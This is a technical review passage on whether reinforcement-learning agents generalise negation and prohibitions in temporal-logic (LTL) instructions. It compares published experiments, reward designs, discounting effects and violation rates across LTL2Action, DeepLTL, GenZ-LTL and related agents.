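León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2020), in *Systematic Generalisation through Task Temporal Logic and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an agent could learn "not" from far fewer examples. Their main environment is a small grid modelled on Minecraft, which the agent sees with itself at the centre. In the paper's 2021 revision, the objects are random patterns of 9 by 9 pixels. The instruction is an extra row in the same picture. A pattern on its own means "get this object". A pattern followed by a special symbol, as in copper∼, means "get something different from copper". In LTL this is F(object ∧ ¬copper), the same form as "not a box". The agent only needs to recognise patterns and interpret the symbol, so it has no words to learn.

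The test maps contain two objects, neither of which the agent has met in training tasks, and only one of them earns a reward. Suppose the map has an axe and a gem, and the gem is the one that pays. The instruction axe∼ is reliable because it leads to the gem, while gem∼ is deceptive because it leads to the axe. Comparing the scores under the two kinds of instruction shows how the agent uses them:

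- An agent that follows instructions scores high with reliable ones and low with deceptive ones.
- An agent that ignores instructions gets the same score with both.
- An agent that overlooks the ∼ and goes to the pictured object scores higher with deceptive instructions.

León and colleagues scaled the scores so that an agent moving at random gets 1.0. A single score is hard to interpret because the agent also loses a little reward at every step. Reaching a wrong object reduces the reward too, but it doesn't seem to end the run. An agent can therefore score far above 1.0 without using the instruction at all, by going quickly to the nearest object and then to the other one if the first gives no reward. The gap between the reliable and deceptive scores is more informative, and the researchers count a result as successful if the reliable score is at least twice the deceptive one.

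After training with six objects, the 2021 revision reports these scores:

| Network | Instruction | Reliable | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | positive | 3.89 | 3.92 |
| Standard | negated | 3.82 | 3.81 |
| Grid-aligned | negated | 2.20 | 0.44 |

The two networks differ in their convolutional layers, which slide small filters across a picture. The standard network uses a design developed for Atari video games, and its filters don't match the squares of the map. One output can therefore mix parts of neighbouring squares, including an object in the instruction row and the ∼ beside it. In the grid-aligned network, the filters fit the squares, so each object and each symbol gets its own output.

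The standard network scores 3.82 on reliable instructions, against 2.20 for the grid-aligned network, but it scores the same on deceptive ones. It has learned to collect objects quickly without using the instruction. Only the grid-aligned network follows "not", scoring five times as high on reliable instructions as on deceptive ones. It learned this from six negated instructions.

With scores of 3.89 and 3.92 on positive instructions, the standard network ignores "get the gem" as completely as it ignores "get something different from the gem". It has trouble with any instruction about unfamiliar objects. Testing only negated instructions would have made this look like a failure to understand "not".

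The 2020 version of the paper reports a similar experiment on a different scale, on which the random agent scores 4.98. When trained with six objects, the standard network scored 5.35 with reliable negated instructions and 5.18 with deceptive ones. With twenty objects, it scored 6.36 and 6.27. The extra objects helped the agent collect rewards but did not make it follow instructions. A network with a single convolutional layer, which turned each object into one number, was trained with six objects and scored 7.38 with reliable instructions and 0.85 with deceptive ones.

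León and colleagues first trained the successful network's vision layer to tell objects apart, using positive tasks with all the objects, including those kept for the test. To check whether this mattered, they also tested a version with the layer left at random settings. After six objects, that version still scored 7.74 with reliable negated instructions and 4.97 with deceptive ones, so the advance training was not essential. But its deceptive score was no lower than a random agent's, so it is weaker evidence of following "not".

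The objects with the lowest and highest numbers also had to be in the training set, so every test object's number fell between those of objects the agent had already used. With twenty training objects, the random layer gave some of them nearly the same number, and the agent failed until the researchers changed three of the objects. The networks did extend "not" to new objects, but only within the range of the training objects.

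### When "copper∼" becomes a single word

The agent in the 3D room used a residual network (ResNet), a deeper convolutional network with shortcuts between layers. After training on 40 negated words, it scored only 0.60 on held-out nouns. In the 2021 revision, León and colleagues trained a ResNet agent on their grid with twenty objects, and it followed negated instructions about new objects well. They traced the conflicting results to when training stops.

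A network overfits when it keeps improving on its training examples in ways that don't carry over to new ones. The usual remedy is early stopping, in which researchers test the agent during training on validation objects they have set aside and keep the copy of the network that does best on them. León and colleagues compared a ResNet chosen this way with one trained until its performance levelled off.

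| ResNet, twenty training objects | Instruction | Reliable | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | positive | 3.30 | 1.10 |
| Early stopping | negated | 3.09 | 1.26 |
| Full training | positive | 3.08 | 1.34 |
| Full training | negated | 1.18 | 1.61 |

Full training hardly changed the network's response to positive instructions but eliminated its response to negated ones. The early-stopped network had learned from the same twenty objects a form of "not" that it could apply to other objects, and further training replaced it with one that worked only on those twenty.

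León and colleagues think the overfitted network stops treating ∼ as a separate symbol and reads copper∼ as one word, the name of a group that contains every training object except copper. This is the same misreading suspected in the footnote about the 3D room. It also explains why the network still follows positive instructions. The rule "go to the object in the instruction row" works for any pattern, including a new one, but a memorised list of names such as copper∼ and wood∼ has no entry for gem∼.

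The researchers also conclude that the overfitted agent does the opposite of what a negated instruction requires, but the evidence for this is weak. The scores of 1.18 and 1.61 have standard deviations of 0.46 and 0.72 over five training runs, so the standard error of their difference is roughly 0.4, about as large as the difference. The scores are enough to conclude that the agent no longer follows "not", but not that it tends to go to the named object, as the agent in the 3D room did after six words.

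#### Where the symbol stands

The position of the negation symbol also affected how agents learned. When León and colleagues put the symbol before the object, agents learned the positive tasks first and could then get stuck. Agents learned positive and negated tasks together when the symbol came after the object.

They doubt that this has anything to do with grammar, because the network takes in the whole instruction at once as part of a picture. They attribute it to length, since a positive instruction occupies one square and a negated one occupies two. When the negation symbol comes second, the network has to use both squares to tell "copper" from "copper∼". They suggest that adding a symbol to positive instructions, which would make both kinds equally long, might also work. Their next paper does this by marking every proposition with either a plus or a minus.

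### Too few examples, or too much training

The two papers thus offer different accounts of why agents fail with "not". In the first account, the agent has seen too few negated words to separate "not" from the nouns. In the second, a few words can be enough, but long training makes the network memorise them, and vision layers that don't suit the environment can prevent it from reading instructions in the first place. The accounts make different predictions:

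| Situation | Too few examples | Overfitting and unsuitable vision layers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only six negated instructions | Every network fails on new objects | A suitable network succeeds | Grid-aligned network: 2.20 reliable, 0.44 deceptive |
| Longer training on the same words | No loss on new objects | Performance on new objects rises, then falls | ResNet: good with early stopping, poor after full training |
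| More words, same network | Improvement | Improvement, because memorising gets harder | 3D room: 0.40, 0.60, 0.78 |

Overfitting and unsuitable vision layers better explain the first two rows, while the third fits both accounts. In the 3D room, accuracy on the training nouns fell from 1.00 to 0.91 as the number of words grew, while accuracy on the held-out nouns rose. This would happen if the examples became harder for the network to memorise.

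Early stopping alone is not enough. In the 2021 revision, León and colleagues chose every network in their main tests by its validation score, and the standard network still ignored its instructions after training with six objects. They class the ResNet as not aligned with MiniGrid, their second environment, yet it generalised there after training with twenty negated instructions, so a suitable network isn't always necessary. More examples and a more suitable design seem to compensate partly for each other, and design seems to matter most when examples are few.

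Nobody has run the experiment that would settle the question for the 3D room, which is to test the agent with 40 negated words at regular intervals during training and check whether accuracy on held-out nouns peaks early and then falls. Hill and colleagues report only one accuracy for each set of words. "Not" is also much easier to learn in the grid, because the instruction shows the object itself, whereas the agent in the room must connect a word to something it sees from many angles. The result with six objects therefore refutes the idea that "not" always takes about a hundred examples, but it doesn't establish how many the agent in the room needed.

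### Avoiding something on the way

All of these tests measure which object the agent ends up at and show little about its route. In the 3D room, an object counts as found only after the agent stays near it and looks at it for five time steps, so the agent can walk past the box on its way to the teddy without penalty. On the grid, stepping on a wrong object lowers its reward, but this applies to every object that doesn't satisfy the current task, under positive and negated instructions alike. The agent can therefore learn to avoid such objects without interpreting ∼. An agent could get a perfect score on either test and still drive through a yellow zone under ¬yellow U blue.

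Tests on full formulas include prohibitions, but most don't report separate results for them. In *Encoding formulas as deep networks*, Kuo, Katz and Barbu (2020) built a small recurrent network for every operator and every proposition, and connected these networks to match the structure of the formula. Each operator's network is reused in every formula that contains that operator, which should make it hard for the agent to tie "not" to a particular noun. On unseen formulas of up to ten elements, the agent succeeded 90% of the time in Symbol, where it writes out a sequence of symbols, and 67% of the time in Craft, another Minecraft-style grid.

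Kuo and colleagues break these results down by formula length, not by operator, so the results don't show how well the network for "not" worked. The Craft result is less impressive than it looks, because a version of the agent that never received the formula succeeded on 48% of the same unseen formulas. In Symbol, that version succeeded on only 15%. More training formulas helped, as more words had in the 3D room. In Symbol, success on unseen formulas was 65% after 1,000 training formulas and 90% after 10,000.

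One later experiment, in León, Shanahan and Belardinelli's *In a Nutshell, the Human Asked for This* (2021), does isolate an avoid clause. They point out that "not p" meant "something different from p" in the earlier tests. In their new formal language, it means that p must be false, so they can write "avoid c until you reach p". They trained agents on at least 200,000 tasks and tested them on objects that had not appeared in training.

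An experiment in an appendix kept the rewards fixed for "avoid c until p" and varied only the instruction the agent received. One version was correct, another left out the prohibition and gave only the goal p, and a third reversed the prohibition, requiring the agent to walk on c until it reached p. An agent that uses the clause should do best with the correct version and worst with the reversed one. The table shows average rewards on 200 maps, where an agent moving at random scores 12.5.

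| Network | Clause correct | Clause left out | Clause reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain layer | 44.6 | 20.3 | 8.7 |
| Plain layer, latent goal | 70.6 | 18.0 | 11.0 |
| Attention | 55.8 | 16.9 | 10.8 |
| Attention, latent goal | 43.8 | 19.9 | 15.0 |
| PrediNet | 17.5 | 19.9 | 8.2 |
| PrediNet, latent goal | 43.6 | 17.5 | 8.4 |

In the "latent goal" design that the paper proposes, one channel of the network processes the map without access to the task. Another combines the map with the instruction and compresses the result into a short description of the current goal. PrediNet is a network whose structure favours comparisons between pairs of features.

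Five of the six networks lose more than half their reward when the clause is missing, so they were using it to stay away from c, an object they had never been trained to avoid. The sixth, the standard PrediNet, does slightly better without the clause than with it. Reversing the clause cuts its score to 8.2, so it does respond to that part of the instruction. A fourth kind of network, not in the table, scored close to the random agent with and without the clause.

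The paper's main results do not reveal PrediNet's problem. On the largest Minecraft maps, the standard PrediNet and the plain layer have almost identical average scores over all kinds of unseen instruction, 38.0 and 37.8. Only the test with the missing clause shows that PrediNet, unlike the plain layer, ignores a new prohibition.

By one criterion in the text, an agent that understands the clause must also score below random when the clause is reversed. León and colleagues say that all the plain and attention networks meet this criterion, but the attention network with a latent goal scored 15.0, above the random score of 12.5. Still, that network's score fell from 43.8 to 19.9 without the clause, which is good evidence that it uses the prohibition.

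These scores combine reaching the goal, the time taken and the penalties for stepping on c, so they don't measure how often agents violate the prohibition. A score of 70.6 could come from an agent that never touches c or from a faster one that occasionally does. León and colleagues also count a task as satisfied after a violation if the agent later reaches p without another one, whereas in LTL such a run permanently violates ¬c U p. The experiment does show that agents can respond to a prohibition on an unfamiliar object.

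### What became of the question

Later research has largely stopped studying whether a network can learn "not" from examples and apply it to new nouns. One alternative is to compute the negation. *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses value functions, which estimate the reward an agent can expect from each action, with a separate estimate for each possible goal. It proves that, under certain assumptions, a fixed operation turns the best value function for a task into the best one for "not this task", so the agent needs no training on negated tasks.

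*A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) simplifies the method by showing that two value functions are enough in environments without randomness, one for a task in which every goal is rewarded and one for a task in which none is. For "not a box", the agent takes the box's estimate from the task where no goal is rewarded and the estimates for all other objects from the task where every goal is. No network takes the word "not" as input, so none can fuse it with a noun. The guarantee doesn't extend to every environment with randomness. In one counterexample, the best behaviour may depend on a number of policies that grows exponentially with the number of goals. Like the two-object tests, the method uses negation to select a goal.

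Neural networks that read logical formulas still sometimes ignore "not". *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) tests for this by removing the negation from a formula and checking whether the network's output changes, a test similar to the one with deceptive instructions on the grid. On combinations not seen in training, transformers that mark each symbol with its absolute position ignored "not" most often, while graph networks and LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, ignored it least often. These networks don't act in an environment, but robots can have the same problem. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (2026) reports success rates of 1% to 15% on negated instructions for three models trained only on affirmative ones.

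Agents that follow LTL formulas get more help from their design. According to *Jaxolotl* (2026), a benchmark suite for such agents, LTL2Action's graph network has one learned list of numbers for each operator and applies the same weights throughout the formula. The "not" above "yellow" is therefore the same input as the "not" above "magenta". Jackermeier and colleagues, who also use a graph network, tested their agent on ¬a U b with one to five pieces to avoid. Its success rate stayed above that of the older agents even with five. Unlike the two-object tests, this test didn't vary whether the agent had met the combination of "not" and the noun before.

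Agents in LetterWorld and ZoneEnv practise avoiding every letter and colour during training, so neither environment tests new combinations of "not" with a letter or colour. Unfamiliar combinations therefore can't explain LTL2Action's violations in ZoneEnv.

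## What reward and training tasks teach about avoidance

An agent can read an avoid clause correctly and still break it, because the reward may make the violation a risk worth taking or the training tasks may have given the agent too little practice at avoidance. Better tasks or more training could fix a lack of practice without any change to the reward, but more training won't help if the reward is at fault, because the agent already does what maximizes its expected reward.

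### Plus one, minus one or nothing

LTL2Action and DeepLTL learn from nearly the same reward. Vaezipoor and colleagues give the LTL2Action agent +1 when progression turns the formula into "true", −1 when it turns the formula into "false", and 0 at every other step. Jackermeier and Abate train DeepLTL on random sequences of reach and avoid sets, with +1 for completing the last reach set, −1 for entering the current avoid set, and 0 otherwise. In both systems a violation ends the episode, so the agent receives −1 and can no longer earn the +1. GenZ-LTL's reward has no such penalty, because its training handles violations as a separate constraint.

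The two schemes differ on nested prohibitions. In ¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U d)), a typical training task for LTL2Action, a step on c after b leaves the formula open, as with φ3, so the agent gets 0. DeepLTL would give −1 for the same step. LTL2Action therefore mainly penalises breaking the outermost clause. Its training sequences in LetterWorld have one to three clauses, so if the three lengths are equally common, only about half of the training clauses carry a direct penalty.

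Both agents discount their rewards. A reward that arrives after t steps is multiplied by γ^t, with γ = 0.998 in ZoneEnv and 0.94 in LetterWorld. This discount makes the agents hurry, which can conflict with avoidance.

### How much risk a shortcut is worth

Suppose a robot in ZoneEnv can reach its goal by a risky route of 100 steps or a safe one of 200. On the risky route it enters a forbidden zone with probability p, always at step 50. The expected discounted rewards are

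risky: (1 − p)γ^100 − pγ^50 = 0.819(1 − p) − 0.905p

safe: γ^200 = 0.670

The risky route has the higher expected return as long as p is below 8.6%. If violations only ended the episode, with no penalty, the limit would be 18%. The −1 penalty therefore about halves the risk the agent accepts. Lowering the limit to 1% would require a penalty of about 15.5.

These figures depend on how much time the shortcut saves:

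| Steps saved by the risky route | Risk accepted with no penalty | Risk accepted with a penalty of 1 | Penalty needed for a limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| 50 | 9.5% | 4.5% | 7.7 |
| 100 | 18% | 8.6% | 15.5 |
| 200 | 33% | 16% | 28.9 |

The risk the agent accepts also depends on how far away the reward is. If both routes were 400 steps longer and the danger still came at step 50, the agent would accept a risk of only 5.2%, because the distant +1 would count for little compared with the nearby −1. A fixed penalty therefore has more influence in long tasks than in short ones.

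### When a large penalty teaches the agent to stay put

Raising the penalty for violations to 15.5 can teach the agent to stand still instead of completing the task safely. Under the rewards of LTL2Action and DeepLTL, a robot that stays on bare floor gets exactly 0. With a penalty of 1, trying the risky route beats doing nothing unless the robot violates the task in more than 47% of attempts. With a penalty of 15.5, that limit drops to 5.5%. A robot early in training will often exceed it, so it learns that moving earns less than standing still and stops getting the practice that would make it safer. Discounting makes this worse because delaying a penalty shrinks it.

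Even a penalty of 1 for reaching a wrong object can lead agents to settle on reaching no object at all. León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2020) gave +1 for a correct object and −1 for a wrong one in *Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the revised version of their study of negated instructions. They had to add a small penalty for every step to prevent this. They searched values from −0.01 to −0.2 and got the best results with −0.1 in the Minecraft-style grid and −0.05 in MiniGrid.

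The time penalty discourages detours as well as idling. Ignoring discounting, a ten-step detour at −0.1 per step loses the agent about as much reward as walking over a wrong object. At −0.2, five steps are enough. At −0.01, the agent would accept a detour of a hundred steps, but it would also have little reason to start moving. León and colleagues describe the aim as stopping agents from avoiding everything while keeping it worthwhile to avoid the wrong objects where possible. The right value depends on the size of the map and the skill of the agent, so a penalty that works in one environment may fail in another.

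### A policy that fails 1% of the time

Discounting can favour a less reliable policy even when the task has no deadline. Jackermeier and Abate adapt an example from Voloshin, Verma and Yue's *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (2023). The agent earns 1 each time the automaton visits an accepting state, and it chooses once between two actions:

- Action a always leads to a loop that visits an accepting state every second step.
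- Action b leads with probability 0.99 to a loop that visits one at every step, and with probability 0.01 to a dead end.

Action a satisfies the formula with certainty and has a discounted return of 1/(1 − γ²). Action b fails 1% of the time and has a discounted return of 0.99/(1 − γ), which is higher than a's for any γ above about 0.01. With γ = 0.998, the return is about 250 for a and 495 for b.

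With γ = 0.998, b would still be preferred at a much higher failure rate, even 49.9%, because its loop yields almost twice as much reward. A single penalty of 1 for the dead end would hardly change this. DeepLTL's training is less extreme, since it gives a reward of +1 only once, at the end of a finite sequence, but the example does describe the objective that the training is meant to approximate.

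Voloshin and colleagues' remedy, eventual discounting, discounts only the visits to accepting states, not the steps between them. It multiplies the reward for each visit by γ^c, where c is the number of visits so far, including that one. Both loops then yield γ + γ² + γ³ + …, however long each lap takes, and b's return is 1% lower because of the dead end. In the two-route example, the agent would take the safe route however small the risk on the other.

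Jackermeier and Abate extend Voloshin and colleagues' guarantee from one formula to a distribution of formulas. The policy with the highest return falls short of the best achievable probability of success by at most

2 log(1/γ) × O,

where O is the largest number of visits to accepting states that any policy makes, on average, in runs that fail. For a task that an agent can finish, such as ¬yellow U blue, a failed run never reaches an accepting state. O is then zero, and the policy with the highest return is also the most reliable one.

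The remedy has a firm guarantee for "not until" tasks, but the bound is much weaker for endless tasks with a permanent prohibition ("never"). A robot that circles between blue and green and has a one in a thousand chance of entering yellow on each lap will eventually fail, but only after about a thousand visits. With γ = 0.998, the bound is then about 4, which is uninformative because probabilities cannot exceed 1.

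Jackermeier and Abate nevertheless discount every step because they consider speed important in practice. Under eventual discounting, an agent that reaches its goal in 100 steps gets no more reward than one that takes 900, and they say they often prefer a faster policy even if it succeeds slightly less often. They explain how to train DeepLTL with eventual discounting but leave the experiment to future work, so its effect on DeepLTL's violations is unknown.

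### The limits of learning "never"

No choice of reward can provide a general guarantee for G¬a. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an agent can learn a formula with a "probably approximately correct" guarantee only if the formula can always be shown to be true or false within some fixed number of steps. Such a guarantee means that, after a number of steps that can be calculated in advance, the learned policy is very likely to be close to the best one, whatever the probabilities in the environment.

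An example shows why G¬a fails this condition. An agent must choose one of two rooms to live in. In the safe room a never occurs, and in the other it occurs with a probability of one in a million at each step. An agent that spends 10,000 steps in the dangerous room has only about a 1% chance of seeing a, but if it stays there forever, it is certain to violate G¬a. More samples would reveal this danger, but however many the agent takes, a could be so rare that they would probably miss it.

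A deadline removes the problem. If the rule is "no a in the next 1,000 steps", the dangerous room breaks it with probability 0.1%, so a wrong choice does little harm. It would also help to know the smallest probability that any event in the environment can have, because the agent could then calculate how long to look. Without a deadline or this knowledge, an agent may learn to obey "never", but nobody can guarantee that it has.

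The theorem is as much an obstacle to other formulas as it is to prohibitions. F a also fails the condition, because a can always come later, and so does ¬a U b. The theorem also doesn't explain the violations in ZoneEnv, because training episodes there last at most 1,000 steps, the robot can sense the zones, and the violations are common enough to appear in a few hundred runs.

However, the usual reward treats "never" differently from "eventually". A finite run can break G¬a on its own but can't satisfy it, so an agent that always obeys it gets only 0. The agent can learn to avoid a only from the −1 it gets for breaking the formula. Vaezipoor and colleagues point out that the agent gets no meaningful signal for a formula such as GF a, which no finite run can satisfy or break.

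### How often training tasks forbid something

If most training tasks contained no prohibition, weak avoidance would be no surprise. The task generators vary a good deal in this respect.

Vaezipoor and colleagues built two task generators for LTL2Action. One produces "partially ordered" tasks, in which the agent works through up to four lists of goals in parallel, with no prohibitions and no way for a run to violate the task. The other produces "avoidance" tasks, in which every step has the form ¬p U q. In LetterWorld, an avoidance task has one or two sequences of one to three steps each. In ZoneEnv, it has one sequence of one or two steps, because the agent got too little reward to learn from longer ones.

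DeepLTL follows a curriculum, a series of stages of increasing difficulty. ZoneEnv is the only environment where the first stage has only things to reach, although Jackermeier and Abate say this is generally the case. The agent there first learns to reach one or two zones in order. Later stages add avoid sets, then larger sets and tasks that require the robot to stay inside a zone. In LetterWorld, the first tasks already contain a letter to reach and a letter to avoid. The agent moves on when it succeeds in 95% of them, and the last stage has three steps with up to three forbidden assignments each. A third environment, FlatWorld, starts with a mixture of tasks with and without something to avoid.

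Guo and colleagues train GenZ-LTL without a curriculum. They list every possible subgoal, each with one assignment to reach and a set of others to avoid, and draw from the list with equal probability. When the agent reaches a subgoal, it gets a new one whose reach and avoid parts both exclude its current position.

These rules determine the share of tasks with a prohibition. With four colours that don't overlap, each GenZ-LTL goal leaves three other colours and so eight possible avoid sets. One of these is empty, so 88% of first subgoals include a prohibition. Later subgoals can't forbid the colour the robot has just reached, which leaves four possible sets, including the empty one, and lowers the share to 75%.

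| Agent and tasks | Tasks with an avoid clause | Most that a task forbids at once |
|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action, partially ordered | 0% | nothing |
| LTL2Action, avoidance, LetterWorld | 100% | two letters |
| LTL2Action, avoidance, ZoneEnv | 100% | one colour |
| DeepLTL, LetterWorld | 100% at first, probably 67% to 100% later | three letters |
| DeepLTL, ZoneEnv | 0% at first, 100% in the next stage | everything but the goal |
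| GenZ-LTL, LetterWorld | over 99% | eleven letters |
| GenZ-LTL, ZoneEnv | 75% to 88% | three colours |

The range for DeepLTL's later stages in LetterWorld is an estimate, because the curriculum limits the size of an avoid set but doesn't specify whether the set can be empty. If every size from zero up to the limit is equally likely, 67% of tasks in the second stage and 98% in the last contain a prohibition.

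How often an agent practises prohibitions doesn't fully explain how well it obeys them. In ZoneEnv, GenZ-LTL practises prohibitions in fewer of its tasks than LTL2Action does with its avoidance generator, yet it violates formulas far less often. LTL2Action's avoidance tasks also never put two propositions under one "not", which is a more telling difference. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, four of the nine formulas that can be violated begin with such a clause, for example ¬(magenta ∨ yellow), and LTL2Action has its four highest violation rates on these. Its violation rate averages 42% on those four and 11% on the other five.

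Part of this gap has a simpler cause, since a clause that forbids two or three colours or letters puts more hazards on the plane or the grid. DeepLTL was trained with larger avoid sets, and its average still rises from 2% on the other five formulas to 6.5% on these four, almost the same ratio as LTL2Action's. It is therefore uncertain how much unfamiliar clauses add to LTL2Action's difficulties.

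The training mix may matter more. Vaezipoor and colleagues tested LTL2Action on LetterWorld tasks with six stages and a letter to avoid at each one. Its average undiscounted reward was at least 0.98, so it succeeded in at least 98% of runs. The agent that Jackermeier and Abate retrained succeeded in only 13% of runs on tasks of the same form. The original agent was also faster, taking about 17 steps per run, judging by its discounted return, compared with 56 in the retest.

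Both teams used the same type of network and the same reward, so neither the network type nor the reward can explain the difference. The retrained agent practised on tasks with and without prohibitions and may also have had less training, so its low scores are weak evidence about what an agent can learn from the reward.

Jackermeier and Abate also trained DeepLTL in LetterWorld without a curriculum, using three-step sequences from the start. The curriculum sped up learning and reduced the differences between seeds. The experiment doesn't test whether starting with nothing forbidden harms avoidance, because LetterWorld's curriculum has no such stage and the results include only the discounted return. DeepLTL violates formulas more often in ZoneEnv, where training starts without prohibitions, than in LetterWorld, but ZoneEnv also requires more precise steering.

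### Clauses that agents satisfy by luck

A task with an avoid clause teaches avoidance only if the forbidden thing is in the way. If the robot is told to reach blue without entering yellow and both yellow zones are behind it, it earns +1 for driving straight to blue even if it ignores the clause.

In LetterWorld one can estimate how often this happens. Suppose the goal is three moves away, so that the agent crosses two squares before it arrives. The forbidden letter occupies two of the other 47 squares. The chance that at least one of the two crossed squares carries it is

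1 − (45/47 × 44/46) ≈ 8%.

An agent that ignored the avoid clause would still succeed 92% of the time. It needs 95% to leave the first stage of DeepLTL's curriculum, so to pass that stage it has to learn only a little more than how to reach its goal. With three forbidden letters, the chance of meeting one rises to 24%.

By the same estimate, an agent that heads straight for the goal and ignores the clause earns an average discounted return of about 0.68, while one that makes a two-step detour whenever the letter is in the way earns about 0.82. Learning to reach the goal therefore adds roughly five times as much return as then learning to avoid the letter. We expect an agent to learn to reach the goal first and to need many more episodes to learn avoidance, since it learns nothing about the clause from eleven out of twelve episodes.

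Luck affects tests as well as training. Jackermeier and Abate built a ZoneEnv layout to test whether an agent considers the prohibition when it chooses a goal. The formula, ¬blue U (green ∨ yellow) ∧ F magenta, allows either green or yellow as the first goal, but the layout makes yellow safer. DeepLTL succeeded in 80% of runs, LTL2Action in 50% and GCRL-LTL in 9%. GCRL-LTL headed for green because it plans its sequence of goals without considering what lies between them. It had averaged 87% on six formulas with random layouts, which largely hid this flaw.

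Guo and colleagues ruled out lucky avoidance in another way, by always placing the forbidden zone between the robot and its goal. They used this layout to compare versions of their own agent with DeepLTL. Training on such layouts would make every prohibition matter, but all the generators described above choose positions at random.

Slow agents have the opposite problem. Their poor skill at reaching goals also causes violations, because they spend longer among the hazards. In LetterWorld, an agent that wanders for 50 squares and ignores a single forbidden letter has only about a one in nine chance of never stepping on it.

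### Is avoidance undervalued, or just hard?

The case that the reward undervalues avoidance rests mostly on calculation. The 8.6% limit and the two-loop example follow from the reward and the discount factor, and they show what an agent that maximises its return perfectly would accept. They do not show whether trained agents make this trade, and several measurements suggest that it is at most part of the reason they ignore avoid clauses.

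LetterWorld is the clearest case. The agent sees the whole grid and its moves have predictable results, so a path over a forbidden letter before the goal is certain to break the outermost clause and earn −1. Any safe path is better, however long, and if there is none, so is standing still. A perfect agent under this reward would never violate a formula, so the trade between speed and risk can't explain why LTL2Action violates the four breakable LetterWorld formulas in 14% to 47% of runs. DeepLTL, which has a similar reward, violates them in 1% to 3%.

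LTL2Action itself can do better on familiar tasks. Vaezipoor and colleagues report an average undiscounted reward of 0.98 in LetterWorld on avoidance tasks like those in its training. This is the success rate minus the violation rate, and the two can't add up to more than 1, so at most 1% of runs permanently violated the task. When the tasks had three parallel sequences, against at most two in training, the average fell to between 0.57 and 0.64, depending on whether the agent had practised on formulas in advance. Up to about 20% of these runs could have violated the task, although some or all of the lost reward may come from runs that didn't finish. Both tests used the same reward function and differed only in their formulas.

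Trading safety for speed is more plausible in ZoneEnv, where steering is imprecise and passing close to a zone is risky. DeepLTL appears to make this trade on the four ZoneEnv formulas from its own paper. Its successful runs average 220 steps, compared with 255 for GenZ-LTL, but it violates the formulas more often. On φ15 and φ10, however, the agent that takes more risk is also slower. DeepLTL takes 524 steps on φ15 and violates it in 12% of runs, compared with 388 steps and 1% for GenZ-LTL. On φ10, LTL2Action takes 421 steps, almost twice as many as DeepLTL, and violates the formula four times as often.

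Discounting could account for a few percentage points of DeepLTL's 9% violation rate on φ10, but probably not for all nine. For a task as long as φ10, even a shortcut that saved 100 steps would justify a risk of only about 7.5%. Going around a single zone should add far fewer steps than that, since a whole successful run on φ12, where the robot can usually drive straight to yellow, takes DeepLTL 116 steps. In many layouts, no forbidden zone is in the way.

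The training curves also point to a lack of skill. Guo and colleagues measured violations at intervals during training and found that the older agents' violation rates fell. They attribute this to the reward, since an agent that gets better at satisfying whole formulas must also get better at obeying the prohibitions in them. If violating prohibitions earned the most reward, we would not expect more training to reduce violations steadily. The older agents' rates stopped falling while they were still above GenZ-LTL's. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the conflict between progress and safety, but a network that has reached the limit of its precision would produce the same curve.

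DeepLTL had much higher violation rates with the four-legged robot, which was harder to control, even though the penalty for a violation was the same. This is further evidence of a lack of skill.

The best evidence that it does matter how training counts a violation comes from the layouts with a forbidden zone in the way. GenZ-LTL differs from DeepLTL both in how it treats violations and in its simplified view of the zones, which makes the task easier to learn. Guo and colleagues tested a version without the simplified view, and it still obeyed the prohibitions better than DeepLTL. The comparison doesn't isolate the treatment of violations, because this version also handles one subgoal at a time and trains without a curriculum.

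A direct test would train one agent several times, changing only the penalty or the discount factor, and count violations and unfinished runs separately. If the reward is the main cause, violations in ZoneEnv should fall as the penalty rises, and successful runs should become longer. If lack of skill is the main cause, a higher penalty should mostly produce unfinished runs. None of these papers reports this test.

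## Experiments that give the policy an explicit list of things to avoid

LTL2Action's policy has to infer from a tree of symbols which zones are hazards at each moment. In DeepLTL, GenZ-LTL and the newer StructLTL, a program instead reads the current reach set and avoid set off the automaton and gives both to the policy. How well this works depends on what the program puts in the sets and how the network processes them.

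### Choosing a goal without looking at the hazards

GCRL-LTL trains on one proposition at a time and uses the automaton mainly to choose goals. Its search compares possible sequences of propositions using learned values, and the agent then pursues the goals in the chosen sequence one by one. Jackermeier and Abate point out that the agent considers prohibitions when carrying out the plan, but not when choosing it.

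They illustrate the problem with (F green ∨ F yellow) ∧ G¬blue, which requires the robot to reach green or yellow and never enter blue. Suppose green is 100 steps away behind a blue zone, and yellow is 250 steps away across open floor. With γ = 0.998, reaching green is worth 0.82 and reaching yellow 0.61, so a search that ignores blue picks green. If the robot enters blue in 40% of its attempts to reach green, always at step 50, and the penalty is 1, the expected return for green is

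0.6 × 0.82 − 0.4 × 0.90 ≈ 0.13.

Yellow is then much the better goal. Careful steering can lower the 40%, but it can't undo the choice of green.

The ZoneEnv layout in which GCRL-LTL succeeded in only 9% of runs was designed to exploit this weakness. LTL2Action succeeded in 50% of runs there, although it violates the breakable formulas far more often than GCRL-LTL does. This is good evidence that the plan caused GCRL-LTL's failures, since GCRL-LTL otherwise steers better than LTL2Action. Because the result comes from a single layout designed to defeat GCRL-LTL, it shows how badly the agent can fail but not how often it would fail in general.

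In FlatWorld, GCRL-LTL never satisfied F(orange ∧ (¬red U magenta)), while DeepLTL always did. This result may have the same cause. The coloured regions in FlatWorld overlap and never move, so a bad plan can fail in every run.

### How DeepLTL builds and reads its list

DeepLTL's program first lists every path from the current automaton state to an accepting cycle. For each state qᵢ on a path, it collects a reach set A⁺ and an avoid set A⁻:

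A⁺ = {a : δ(qᵢ, a) = qᵢ₊₁}

A⁻ = {a : δ(qᵢ, a) is neither qᵢ nor qᵢ₊₁}

Here δ(q, a) is the state to which assignment a moves the automaton from q.

The network turns each set into a list of numbers with the formula

e_A = ρ(Σ φ(a)),

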